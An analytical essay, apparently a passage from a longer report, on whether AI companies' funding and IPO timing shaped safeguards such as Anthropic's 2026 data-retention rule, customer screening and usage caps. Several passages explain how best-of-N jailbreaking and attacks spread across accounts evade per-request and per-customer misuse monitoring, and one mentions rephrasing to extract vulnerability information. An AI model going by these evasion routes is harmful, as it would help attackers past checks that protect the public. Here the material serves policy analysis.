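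If shareholders sued over revenue lost to an identity check, Anthropic's directors could answer that the company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires them to weigh the interests of people outside it. But the law doesn't require them to adopt the check. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so a person defrauded by a poorly screened customer can't use it to demand better screening.

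The trust's power also has limits. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects it to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and he regards it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investors influence both the trust and the board. It also suggests that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety arrangements do. The founders' voting majority makes direct control by outside investors unlikely, but Anthropic still needs to raise money from them.

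Employees have the most obvious personal interest in the share price. Dina reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. In Stein's model, that is enough to make managers sacrifice too much of next year's earnings for this year's. Most employees don't set safeguards, and many joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But unlike the trustees, the people who can help the founders overrule the trust get richer when revenue grows.

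## The 2026 data-retention rule for Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all customer prompts to its strongest models, and all the models' responses, for 30 days. The rule overrode some businesses' zero-data-retention contracts. After many of those businesses objected, Anthropic announced a redesign on 1 September and let some of them use the models without retention in the meantime. Anthropic was preparing to go public throughout this period, so the safeguard's timeline can be compared with that of a very large share sale.

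### What the rule required

The rule covered what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models. In June there were two, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Claude Mythos 5 was open only to vetted customers, while Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model with extra safeguards, mainly against hacking and misuse in biology.

The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored for safety purposes, or for businesses on standard contracts. Businesses with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they used a Mythos-class model. Forrester warned them in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that there was "no opt-out."

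These customers could still use older Claude models on the old terms. They could also turn on retention in one workspace, a separately managed part of an account, and leave the others as they were. The rule therefore threatened little of Anthropic's existing revenue, but it put at risk the extra money these customers would have spent on a better model.

Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that prevented copying and logged every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless the company needed it for an investigation or had to keep it by law.

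### What single-request checks miss

Under zero data retention, automated systems check each request and then discard it. An attacker can defeat this check with best-of-N jailbreaking, which involves sending hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past the check, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of at least one success. A system that could compare the requests would soon detect that they were nearly identical.

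Anthropic might catch that attack by counting an account's refused requests, without storing any text. Counting doesn't help when every request looks harmless, such as one for a program that lists the computers on a network and another for a way to find old passwords. Both a company's security team and a gang planning to extort the company make requests like these.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic's September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, says that some attackers also steal the credentials of Anthropic's business customers. An identity check at sign-up can't stop these attackers, because the account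 belongs to a genuine customer. Unusual behaviour over several days might reveal them, but only if someone has kept a record of it.

### How customers responded

The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). Mentat is a minor website, but TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* links to an earlier story that also reports limits on Microsoft's staff and gives data retention as the reason. At the time, Microsoft was reselling Claude models, including Fable 5, through its cloud.

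Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rule "carries real costs" with customers, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI also mentions an anonymous Claude user whose company's lawyers had refused to approve Fable 5.

Many of the objections were practical. A company that lets another supplier store its data has to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Rules on privileged legal material or drug-safety reports may also restrict who can read the data, and Anthropic's customers hadn't trained and cleared its reviewers to do so.

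CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further, claiming that storing such data violates the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. That claim is too strong, because the GDPR allows companies to store personal data if they have a lawful reason and protect it properly. A bank's lawyers could still reasonably decide that approving the arrangement wasn't worth the trouble.

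Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers about a solution. It worked with a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and with leaders at companies such as Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. Their involvement doesn't prove that each had refused to use Fable. One firm said the new design let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously couldn't. This suggests that the old rule had cost Anthropic sales, although Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

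Mowshowitz writes that the S-1 discusses Fable's data-retention problems on page 49. Nolan and EconoTimes both reported the third-quarter results, but neither attributes a specific amount of lost revenue to the rule.

### How Anthropic revised it

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests while preserving zero data retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), customers can keep the data themselves or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys the customers control. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal, but not the prompts or responses behind it.

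The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required data in their own clouds. According to Popular AI, Reuters found that Anthropic had been developing the system for months, so it can't have started in response to OpenAI's preview. It probably also started before it knew its sales for the third quarter, which began on 1 July.

Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

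*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) confirmed the next day that the release was a public beta.

| | June rule | Interim terms from 1 September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
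|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers using their platforms | Nobody | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| What the automated checks examine | Requests over 30 days | Each request separately | Requests over a rolling period |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | Nobody has stored conversations to review | The customer's staff |
| Who pays for storage | Presumably Anthropic, for data it held | Nobody | The customer |

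The Stack points out that monitoring remains compulsory under the new system. Anthropic usually runs the automated checks, although Amazon and Google run them on some of their own platforms. When the checks find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then investigates.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing and moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer also has to find people to handle the alerts. For large regulated companies, the main drawback of the June rule was losing control of their data, and they seem to prefer paying these costs to letting a supplier read it.

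### Whether the new system protects as well

A bank has good reason to act on an alert that a thief is using its account, and its staff can tell more easily than Anthropic's whether an odd request is legitimate. But alerting the customer is useless if the customer is the attacker, such as a front company for a hacking group. Anthropic reduces this risk by checking whether organisations are eligible, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where customers apply, states that applying doesn't guarantee access. The September announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores its alerts.

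Separate storage could also hide an attack spread across several customers. Suppose a thief steals credentials from five companies and sends 40 requests through each. Under the June rule, Anthropic could have compared all 200 requests if the five companies bought Claude from it directly. If the new system examines each company's data separately, it will never analyze more than 40 of them together. Anthropic says it can monitor across accounts, but this may mean accounts within one company. The June rule had a similar gap, because data from customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's platforms stayed with those providers.

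The clearest loss of protection came in the almost 12 weeks between 1 September and the public beta. Anthropic had argued that it wasn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data, so by its own argument, eligible customers had inadequate monitoring during that time. The danger may have been small if most of them were banks with good security teams, but attackers can steal a bank's credentials too.

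### Other reasons for the third-quarter slowdown

Suppose customers with zero data retention supplied a fifth of second-quarter revenue, or $2.3 billion, and the rule stopped their spending from growing. If their spending would otherwise have grown 144%, as total revenue did that quarter, the rule would have cost Anthropic $3.3 billion, or 30% of the $11.2 billion it lost to slower growth. For the rule to account for the full $11.2 billion, those customers would have had to supply about two-thirds of revenue.

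That calculation overstates the rule's effect. Growth of 144% in a quarter was never likely to last, and when capacity is short, other customers can use whatever these customers don't. The slowdown also has several other possible explanations.

Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. If usage had been the same without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. On 1 September, Anthropic also began charging 75% less when Claude reuses information it has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That change could have affected only the last month of the quarter, and the lower price may have increased usage.

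Businesses were already complaining about their AI bills a week before the retention rule began. Matt Rogers, who heads the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, Marcus (2026) suspected that the popularity of low-cost models and the decline of "tokenmaxxing", a fashion for using as much AI as possible, had hurt demand. Anthropic was exposed to any drop in demand because about 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who paid by usage, according to Kedrosky (2026) in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. Kedrosky also thinks growth is slowing as the boom in AI coding ends.

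**Weaker models and a stronger rival.** The unpopular models Mowshowitz blames were Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the rival was OpenAI's Astra. Customers who refused the retention rule were left with the older models, which would have made this problem worse for them.

TechRadar also links to stories about Anthropic blocking access to Fable 5 on the US government's orders and later restoring it, all between the June launch and the start of September. If the interruption fell in June, it would have reduced second-quarter sales and made third-quarter growth look better.

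Some people think customers use less AI in the third quarter. A summer lull should have slowed OpenAI's sales too, so comparing the two companies' sales over the same months would help separate seasonal effects from problems specific to Anthropic.

The rule probably slowed growth somewhat, since Anthropic acknowledged a downside and large customers were unable or unwilling to accept the rule. But lower spending and better rival models could easily have slowed growth more, because they affected almost everyone who bought Claude.

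Anthropic's fourth-quarter results alone won't show whether the rule held back spending on Fable. Fable 5.1, cheaper long-running agents and the return of zero data retention all arrived on the same day, so any of them could explain a recovery. To isolate the rule's effect, Anthropic would have to publish separate figures for customers with zero data retention. If those customers' spending on Fable jumped in September while other customers' spending didn't, the rule had probably been holding it back.

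### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic may have weakened the safeguard to recover revenue. It described the September changes as a response to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", which groups the rule with ordinary reasons for losing a sale. The interim terms are the best evidence for this view, because Anthropic could have kept the June rule until the replacement was ready but chose to go without the monitoring.

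The design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks more like an attempt to get similar protection at a lower commercial cost. A company that only wanted its customers back could have permanently restored zero data retention and avoided months of work. OpenAI's parallel system also suggests that engineers at both companies thought they could detect patterns without holding customers' data.

To measure how much protection Anthropic gave up, testers could run the same simulated attacks under the June rule, the interim terms and the new system, and compare how many each detected. They should include attacks by the customer itself and attacks spread across several companies, because the new system is most likely to do worse on those. It would also help to know how many cases of misuse Anthropic found in the summer only because it had 30 days of data. If it found none, Anthropic gave up very little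 protection under the interim terms.

The customers may also have been right. They have duties to clients and patients regardless of Anthropic's revenue, and a supplier that stores prompts from many banks and hospitals is an attractive target for thieves. Friction-adding safeguards can harm outsiders, in this case the people whose records a bank or hospital might put into a prompt. Customers who had negotiated zero data retention also had good reason to object when Anthropic overrode it for its strongest models.

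Privacy concerns alone don't explain who benefited from the change, because non-enterprise subscribers also type private things into Claude and the June rule still applies to them. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, but they also have legal duties that most individuals don't, so the difference in treatment doesn't prove a commercial motive.

Anthropic's choice of eligible customers would be more informative. Anthropic states on its help page that it will notify some organisations that they can use Fable with zero data retention. Privacy duties probably guided the decision if a small clinic qualifies as easily as a large bank, but revenue probably did if only big spenders qualify. Another useful sign will be whether Anthropic makes customers on the interim terms move to the new system now that it exists, as it said it would, or lets them stay without monitoring across requests.

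### Whether the listing mattered

| Date in 2026 | Data retention | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 |
| 9 June | 30-day rule begins | |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces the new system and restores zero data retention for eligible customers | |
| 26 October | | Anthropic publishes the S-1 |
| 18 November | | Anthropic prices its shares |
| 23 November | New system enters public beta | |

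The timing of the rule counts against the hypothesis. Anthropic said its draft filing gave it the option to go public after the regulator's review, and eight days later it imposed a condition that it must have known some large customers would dislike. A company trying to show investors the fastest possible growth would have launched Fable 5 on the old terms. However, Anthropic may have been willing to release such a capable model to the public only because of the rule. If it would otherwise not have launched Fable 5 at all, launching it with the rule brought in more revenue.

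The revision fits the hypothesis better. Anthropic made it about eight weeks before publishing the S-1, and September's sales counted towards the third-quarter results that investors saw on 2 November. Eligible customers also had zero data retention the whole time Anthropic was marketing its shares. PYMNTS mentions the expected listing as background to the change but doesn't report that it influenced the decision.

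A company with no plans to sell shares would also have wanted America's largest banks as customers. OpenAI's preview gave Anthropic another reason to hurry, because the banks could now cite a rival that promised monitoring without taking their data. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic's valuation, as distinct from its sales, affected the revision. Internal messages linking the interim terms to the listing would be direct evidence. OpenAI can't serve as a comparison, because it was also seeking new money.

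On 30 November, soon after it listed, Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is hard to explain as an attempt to maximise short-term revenue.

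The delay came ten days after the offering closed, though, so Anthropic didn't have to sell its shares while that news could lower the price. The timing fits Stein's model, in which managers postpone costly decisions until after a sale, but the AI model may not have been ready for release any earlier. The shares reached a new closing high that day, so investors don't seem to have minded the delay much, although other news could have raised the price.

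## Customer screening and usage caps compared with funding dates

The loosening of the data-retention rule before Anthropic's listing partly fits the hypothesis, but a single policy can fit by chance. If revenue multiples generally discourage safeguards, we should see AI companies loosen them in the months before a financing and wait until the months after it to add new ones. Any they add beforehand should reduce sales only slightly.

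The table lists nine changes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chatbot company Character.AI made in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out usage caps because companies often impose them to save computing capacity.

| Policy change | Type | Stated reason | Customers or revenue affected | Nearest funding event | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI verifies organisations, April 2025 | Onboarding check | Reduce unsafe use | Developers who want the newest models | $40 billion round, about two weeks earlier | Tightened |
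| Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Screening and refusal | National security | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | $13 billion round, two days earlier | Wider enforcement in 2026 |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, October 2025 | Age check and usage cap | Possible harm to teenagers | About 10% of users | Funding talks, about two months earlier | None known |
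| OpenAI starts predicting users' ages, January 2026 | Age check | Protect teenagers | Users it judges to be under 18 | March 2026 round, about two months later | None known |
| xAI limits Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Usage cap | Stop sexualised images of real people | Free users, then everyone | $20 billion round, three days earlier | Tightened within a week |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Screening and refusal | Let defenders fix software flaws first | Almost all customers | Rounds in February and May 2026 | Partly loosened in June |
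| Anthropic requires 30-day data retention, June 2026 | Monitoring and retention | Detect misuse across requests | Businesses with zero data retention | Draft S-1, eight days earlier | Loosened in September |
| Anthropic expands enforcement, August and September 2026 | Screening and refusal | Catch rule-breakers sooner | Customers who supplied 5% to 7% of revenue | November listing, two to three months later | None known |
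| OpenAI requires security keys for cyber access, October 2026 | Onboarding check | Account security | Individual security researchers | November round, about a month later | None known |

OpenAI's organisation checks, Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies and xAI's limits on Grok came soon after each company had raised money. OpenAI's age prediction, Anthropic's wider enforcement and OpenAI's security keys came in the months before a financing. The restricted release of Mythos Preview fell within eight weeks of two rounds, one before it and one after. The other two safeguards are hard to place, because Character.AI's talks apparently never led to a round and a draft filing raises no money.

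The hypothesis predicts that more safeguards will follow a financing than precede it, but the table doesn't show that. It can't rule out a modest effect either. With only six changes, a split of five to one in the predicted direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Anthropic later loosened two of the safeguards. It relaxed the retention rule in the months before its listing, as the hypothesis predicts. But it opened a version of its strongest model to the public in June, just after the May round, when it had less need to impress investors.

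The hypothesis also predicts weaker safeguards at companies with higher multiples. xAI had the highest multiple of the four, at 78 in July 2026, and its first response to the abuse of Grok was weak. But Character.AI was hoping for a multiple of 33 when it gave up a tenth of its users. This comparison provides little evidence because it covers only four companies, with very different products and founders.

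### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already barred customers in China and some other countries from using Claude, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from those countries were getting around the ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic therefore excluded companies that those countries control through ownership, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

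An executive told the Financial Times that blocking sales to Chinese firms would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic was then valued at $183 billion (Daily Tribune, 2025). When it announced the funding round that set this valuation, on 2 September, it gave its annualised revenue as more than $5 billion.

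If the exclusion cost $200 million a year, Anthropic lost 4% of its annualised revenue. Investors had just valued the company at about 37 times that revenue, so at the same multiple the loss would have lowered the valuation by about $7.3 billion.

The valuation still rose, to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Annualised revenue had reached $14 billion by February, so the $200 million was only about 2% of what Anthropic had gained in the meantime, and an investor looking at the totals could hardly have noticed it. A fast-growing company's valuation can evidently rise despite a safeguard of this size, but the case is weak evidence on whether investors would accept one that visibly slowed growth.

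Anthropic may also have given up less revenue than the executive forecast. Its weekly limits on subscribers had begun a week earlier because it was short of computing capacity, so other customers could use some of the capacity the excluded companies freed. Companies that had used subsidiaries to evade one rule could also use resellers to evade the next, and some of the flagged revenue in the S-1 a year later may have come from them.

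The exclusion might protect Anthropic's later sales as well as national security. Anthropic warned that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and then compete with American companies worldwide.

Announcing the exclusion two days after the round fits Stein's model, because Anthropic no longer had to sell shares while investors considered the lost revenue. But the new investors had probably spent weeks examining the company, and Anthropic could have told them about the plan privately. The date of the decision would be more informative than the date of the announcement. If Anthropic had the rule ready in July, it delayed a security measure until it had its money, but there was no delay if it settled the details at the end of August.

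### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, was considering a sale or a new funding round in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that executives had discussed raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion, or about 33 times its annualised revenue of $30 million.

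On 29 October, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat. About 10% of its 20 million users would leave the app as a result, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI will ban teens from speaking to its chatbots* (2025). The company first limited minors to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November. It also introduced age checks, Fortune (2025) reported.

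A company trying to maximise its revenue multiple would not normally turn away a tenth of its users so soon after seeking investors. But several families had sued Character.AI, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with one of its chatbots. The day before the announcement, two American senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. Investors may have feared the lawsuits more than the loss of users, in which case the company's own ban could have made it easier to raise money.

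The chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing. He pointed to new research on the risks of chatbots, although the company's statement also mentioned questions from regulators. He accepted that some users would leave but worried that they would move to platforms without such a rule, so he welcomed the senators' bill. Company A in the earlier example would reason the same way, because it loses customers to company B unless both have to adopt the check. Anand also expected to bring text chat back for minors once the technology improved.

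Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported winning bids of over $32 million from one buyer for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

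The ban probably didn't cause the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from a court declaration by a later chief executive, Colin Adams. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If minors supplied 10% of peak revenue, losing them cost about $530,000 a month, or 6% of that deficit.

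The ban may even have reduced the company's losses. If minors also used 10% of the computing, their departure saved $1 million a month, almost twice what they paid. They may have used more than 10%, since TIME reports that the youngest generations were the core of an audience that spent more than an hour a day on the app. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

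Buyers didn't apply a fixed revenue multiple at the end. The two bids together came to about ten months of revenue at its peak rate, a multiple of 0.8, compared with the multiple of 33 under discussion in 2025.

### Identity checks at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models. To do so, someone at the organisation had to supply a government-issued ID from a supported country. The purpose was to reduce unsafe use, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025).

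OpenAI required even organisations in its highest spending tier to verify before they could use the o3 model, and customers complained about this in a thread on its developer forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*. Binance, by contrast, helped its largest traders avoid identity checks. Some of the OpenAI customers who couldn't verify were probably honest. One had used an identity document to verify a personal account and then couldn't verify a business account that was older than ChatGPT. Another user advised finding a different document or waiting 90 days.

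The rules have since become stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, and OpenAI may also check a company's registration and tax records. Customers who fail verification can keep the access they already had. The check therefore threatens growth more than existing revenue, as Anthropic's retention rule did.

OpenAI also verifies the businesses that advertise with it, though it doesn't ask them for personal identity documents. Meta considered verifying all its advertisers only when unverified ones supplied almost half its advertising revenue. OpenAI's advertising business is new, so it had much less revenue to lose. A company that waits to add a safeguard until it depends on the sales the safeguard would threaten may find it much harder to accept.

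Some checks can increase sales. In January 2026 OpenAI began using people's behaviour to estimate whether they were under 18, and adults it misjudges can prove their age. It had planned to let adults create erotic content with ChatGPT. A reliable age check would make it easier to sell such a product without supplying it to children.

The same is true of Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity. OpenAI's models normally refuse some requests that could help a hacker, and Daybreak reduces these refusals for approved customers. The scheme has two levels, Blue and Red. Individual users need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves who is signing in. Existing users had to meet the account-security requirements, including the key, by 1 October 2026 or lose access. To use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation also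 needs separate approval and must connect from an approved internet address.

All this is a lot of friction for a security researcher, but OpenAI might otherwise refuse such requests from everyone, in which case Daybreak adds sales. Whether a trusted-access scheme is a costly safeguard depends on what the company would have done without it.

OpenAI imposed the security-key deadline while it was seeking new money, which counts slightly against the hypothesis. It also withdrew access from some individual Blue users after finding an error in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A company unwilling to lose any sale might have let them stay. But individual researchers probably supply very little of OpenAI's revenue, so investors would have had no reason to notice either decision.

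### Grok and Project Glasswing

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing on the social network X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that nobody, including subscribers, would be able to use Grok on X to edit real people into revealing clothing.

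The first limit left the harmful feature available to anyone who paid. X argued that paying users would be easier to hold to account, but the limit also gave people a reason to subscribe, so it may have raised revenue. The second limit removed part of what subscribers had been paying for.

xAI had announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, so both limits came just after it had secured money. Public anger explains the dates better. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that week, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. If the round had closed a month later, xAI would probably have faced the same pressure to act in January.

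Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before any regulator required it to. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which could help criminals as easily as defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let launch partners use the model for defensive work. Anthropic says it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Other security professionals can apply for access to certain models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

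Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up. Its annualised revenue still rose from more than $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in May, so the restriction didn't prevent very fast growth. Withholding a new model also can't lower annualised revenue the way cutting off a paying customer does, because there are no existing sales to lose. To estimate the loss, an investor would have to compare actual growth with the growth a general release might have brought, which is much harder to judge.

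If computing capacity was too scarce for a general release, Anthropic also gave up fewer sales than the long list of excluded customers suggests.

### Usage caps as rationing

Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers on 28 August 2025, five days before it announced its $13 billion funding round. Its main reason was a shortage of capacity. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic told customers some people were running Claude "24/7 in the background" and that the limits would help it keep the service reliable. The limits were therefore not primarily a safeguard that reduced sales, so their timing is not good evidence against the hypothesis.

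Anthropic set two weekly limits, one for all models and one for Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reports that they would affect fewer than 5% of users. According to VentureBeat, most subscribers to the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the cheaper Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a customer could reach the Sonnet limit only by running more than one copy of Claude at once.

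Customers on the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could buy more usage at the standard price for developers, according to TechBriefly (2025). A cap with this option can raise revenue. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month for usage that would cost $1,000 at developers' prices, and a new cap allows only $600 worth. If the subscriber buys the other $400 worth, the company's monthly revenue from that customer rises from $200 to $600. If the subscriber cancels, the company loses $200 a month. In this example, total revenue rises if more than one capped subscriber buys the extra usage for every two who cancel.

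If the subscriber just uses Claude less, revenue stays the same and the company uses less computing power. These outcomes don't depend on whether the capped usage was dangerous.

The weekly limits had some protective purpose. Anthropic also wanted to stop people from sharing accounts and reselling access, and resellers can supply customers whom the company would refuse. A cap makes reselling less attractive but doesn't identify the resellers. To judge how far a cap serves as a safeguard, outsiders could check whether the company keeps it when computing becomes plentiful and whether customers can pay to remove it.

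The 2025 limits were mostly rationing by the second test, since Max subscribers could pay to exceed them, and removing such a limit isn't reckless. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it dropped the separate Opus cap for people who could use the new model, which was also much cheaper than the previous Opus. Someone who counted every cap as a safeguard would have recorded Anthropic tightening its policy just before one funding round and loosening it about three months before the next, although both changes would have been largely irrelevant to misuse.

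### Why the dates are weak evidence

AI companies raise money so often that almost any policy change falls near a round. Anthropic announced funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, then went public in November 2026. Of the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026, 21 were within two calendar months of one of those events and 14 were within one month, even without counting tender offers and loans. A policy change made at a random time would therefore usually appear related to fundraising.

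Companies also choose which changes to announce, and they have more reason to publicise a new restriction than a loosened one. If a company tightened ten policies and loosened ten in a year, but announced eight of the tightened policies and two of the loosened ones, it would appear to have tightened four times as often as it loosened. Even new restrictions can go unannounced. TechBriefly reports that Anthropic had quietly limited the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, weeks before it explained the weekly caps.

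Including broader safety policies in the table could also change the count. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the protections it applies as its models become more capable, in February 2026, the same month as a funding round. The table excludes this revision because the policy doesn't determine which customers can buy Claude or how much they can use.

Regulatory action, model launches and financing can also coincide. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026 because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The shutdown came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the retention rule and less than two weeks after it submitted its draft S-1. Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. The launch, the rule and the shutdown all affected June's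 sales, so monthly revenue can't show the effect of any one of them.

The shutdown also gave investors a reason to want stronger safeguards. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found that they could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and they took this finding to the White House. Anthropic considered the problem minor. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. If so, OpenAI's stricter rules for cyber access could reflect concern about revenue rather than a willingness to give it up.

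Dates fixed in advance, like the vesting dates that Edmans and colleagues used, would make a better test. After a listing, employees and early investors usually must wait several months to sell most of their shares, and the offering terms set the length of that wait. Researchers with access to Anthropic's internal enforcement records could compare how readily the company closes suspicious accounts in the weeks before and after the wait ends.
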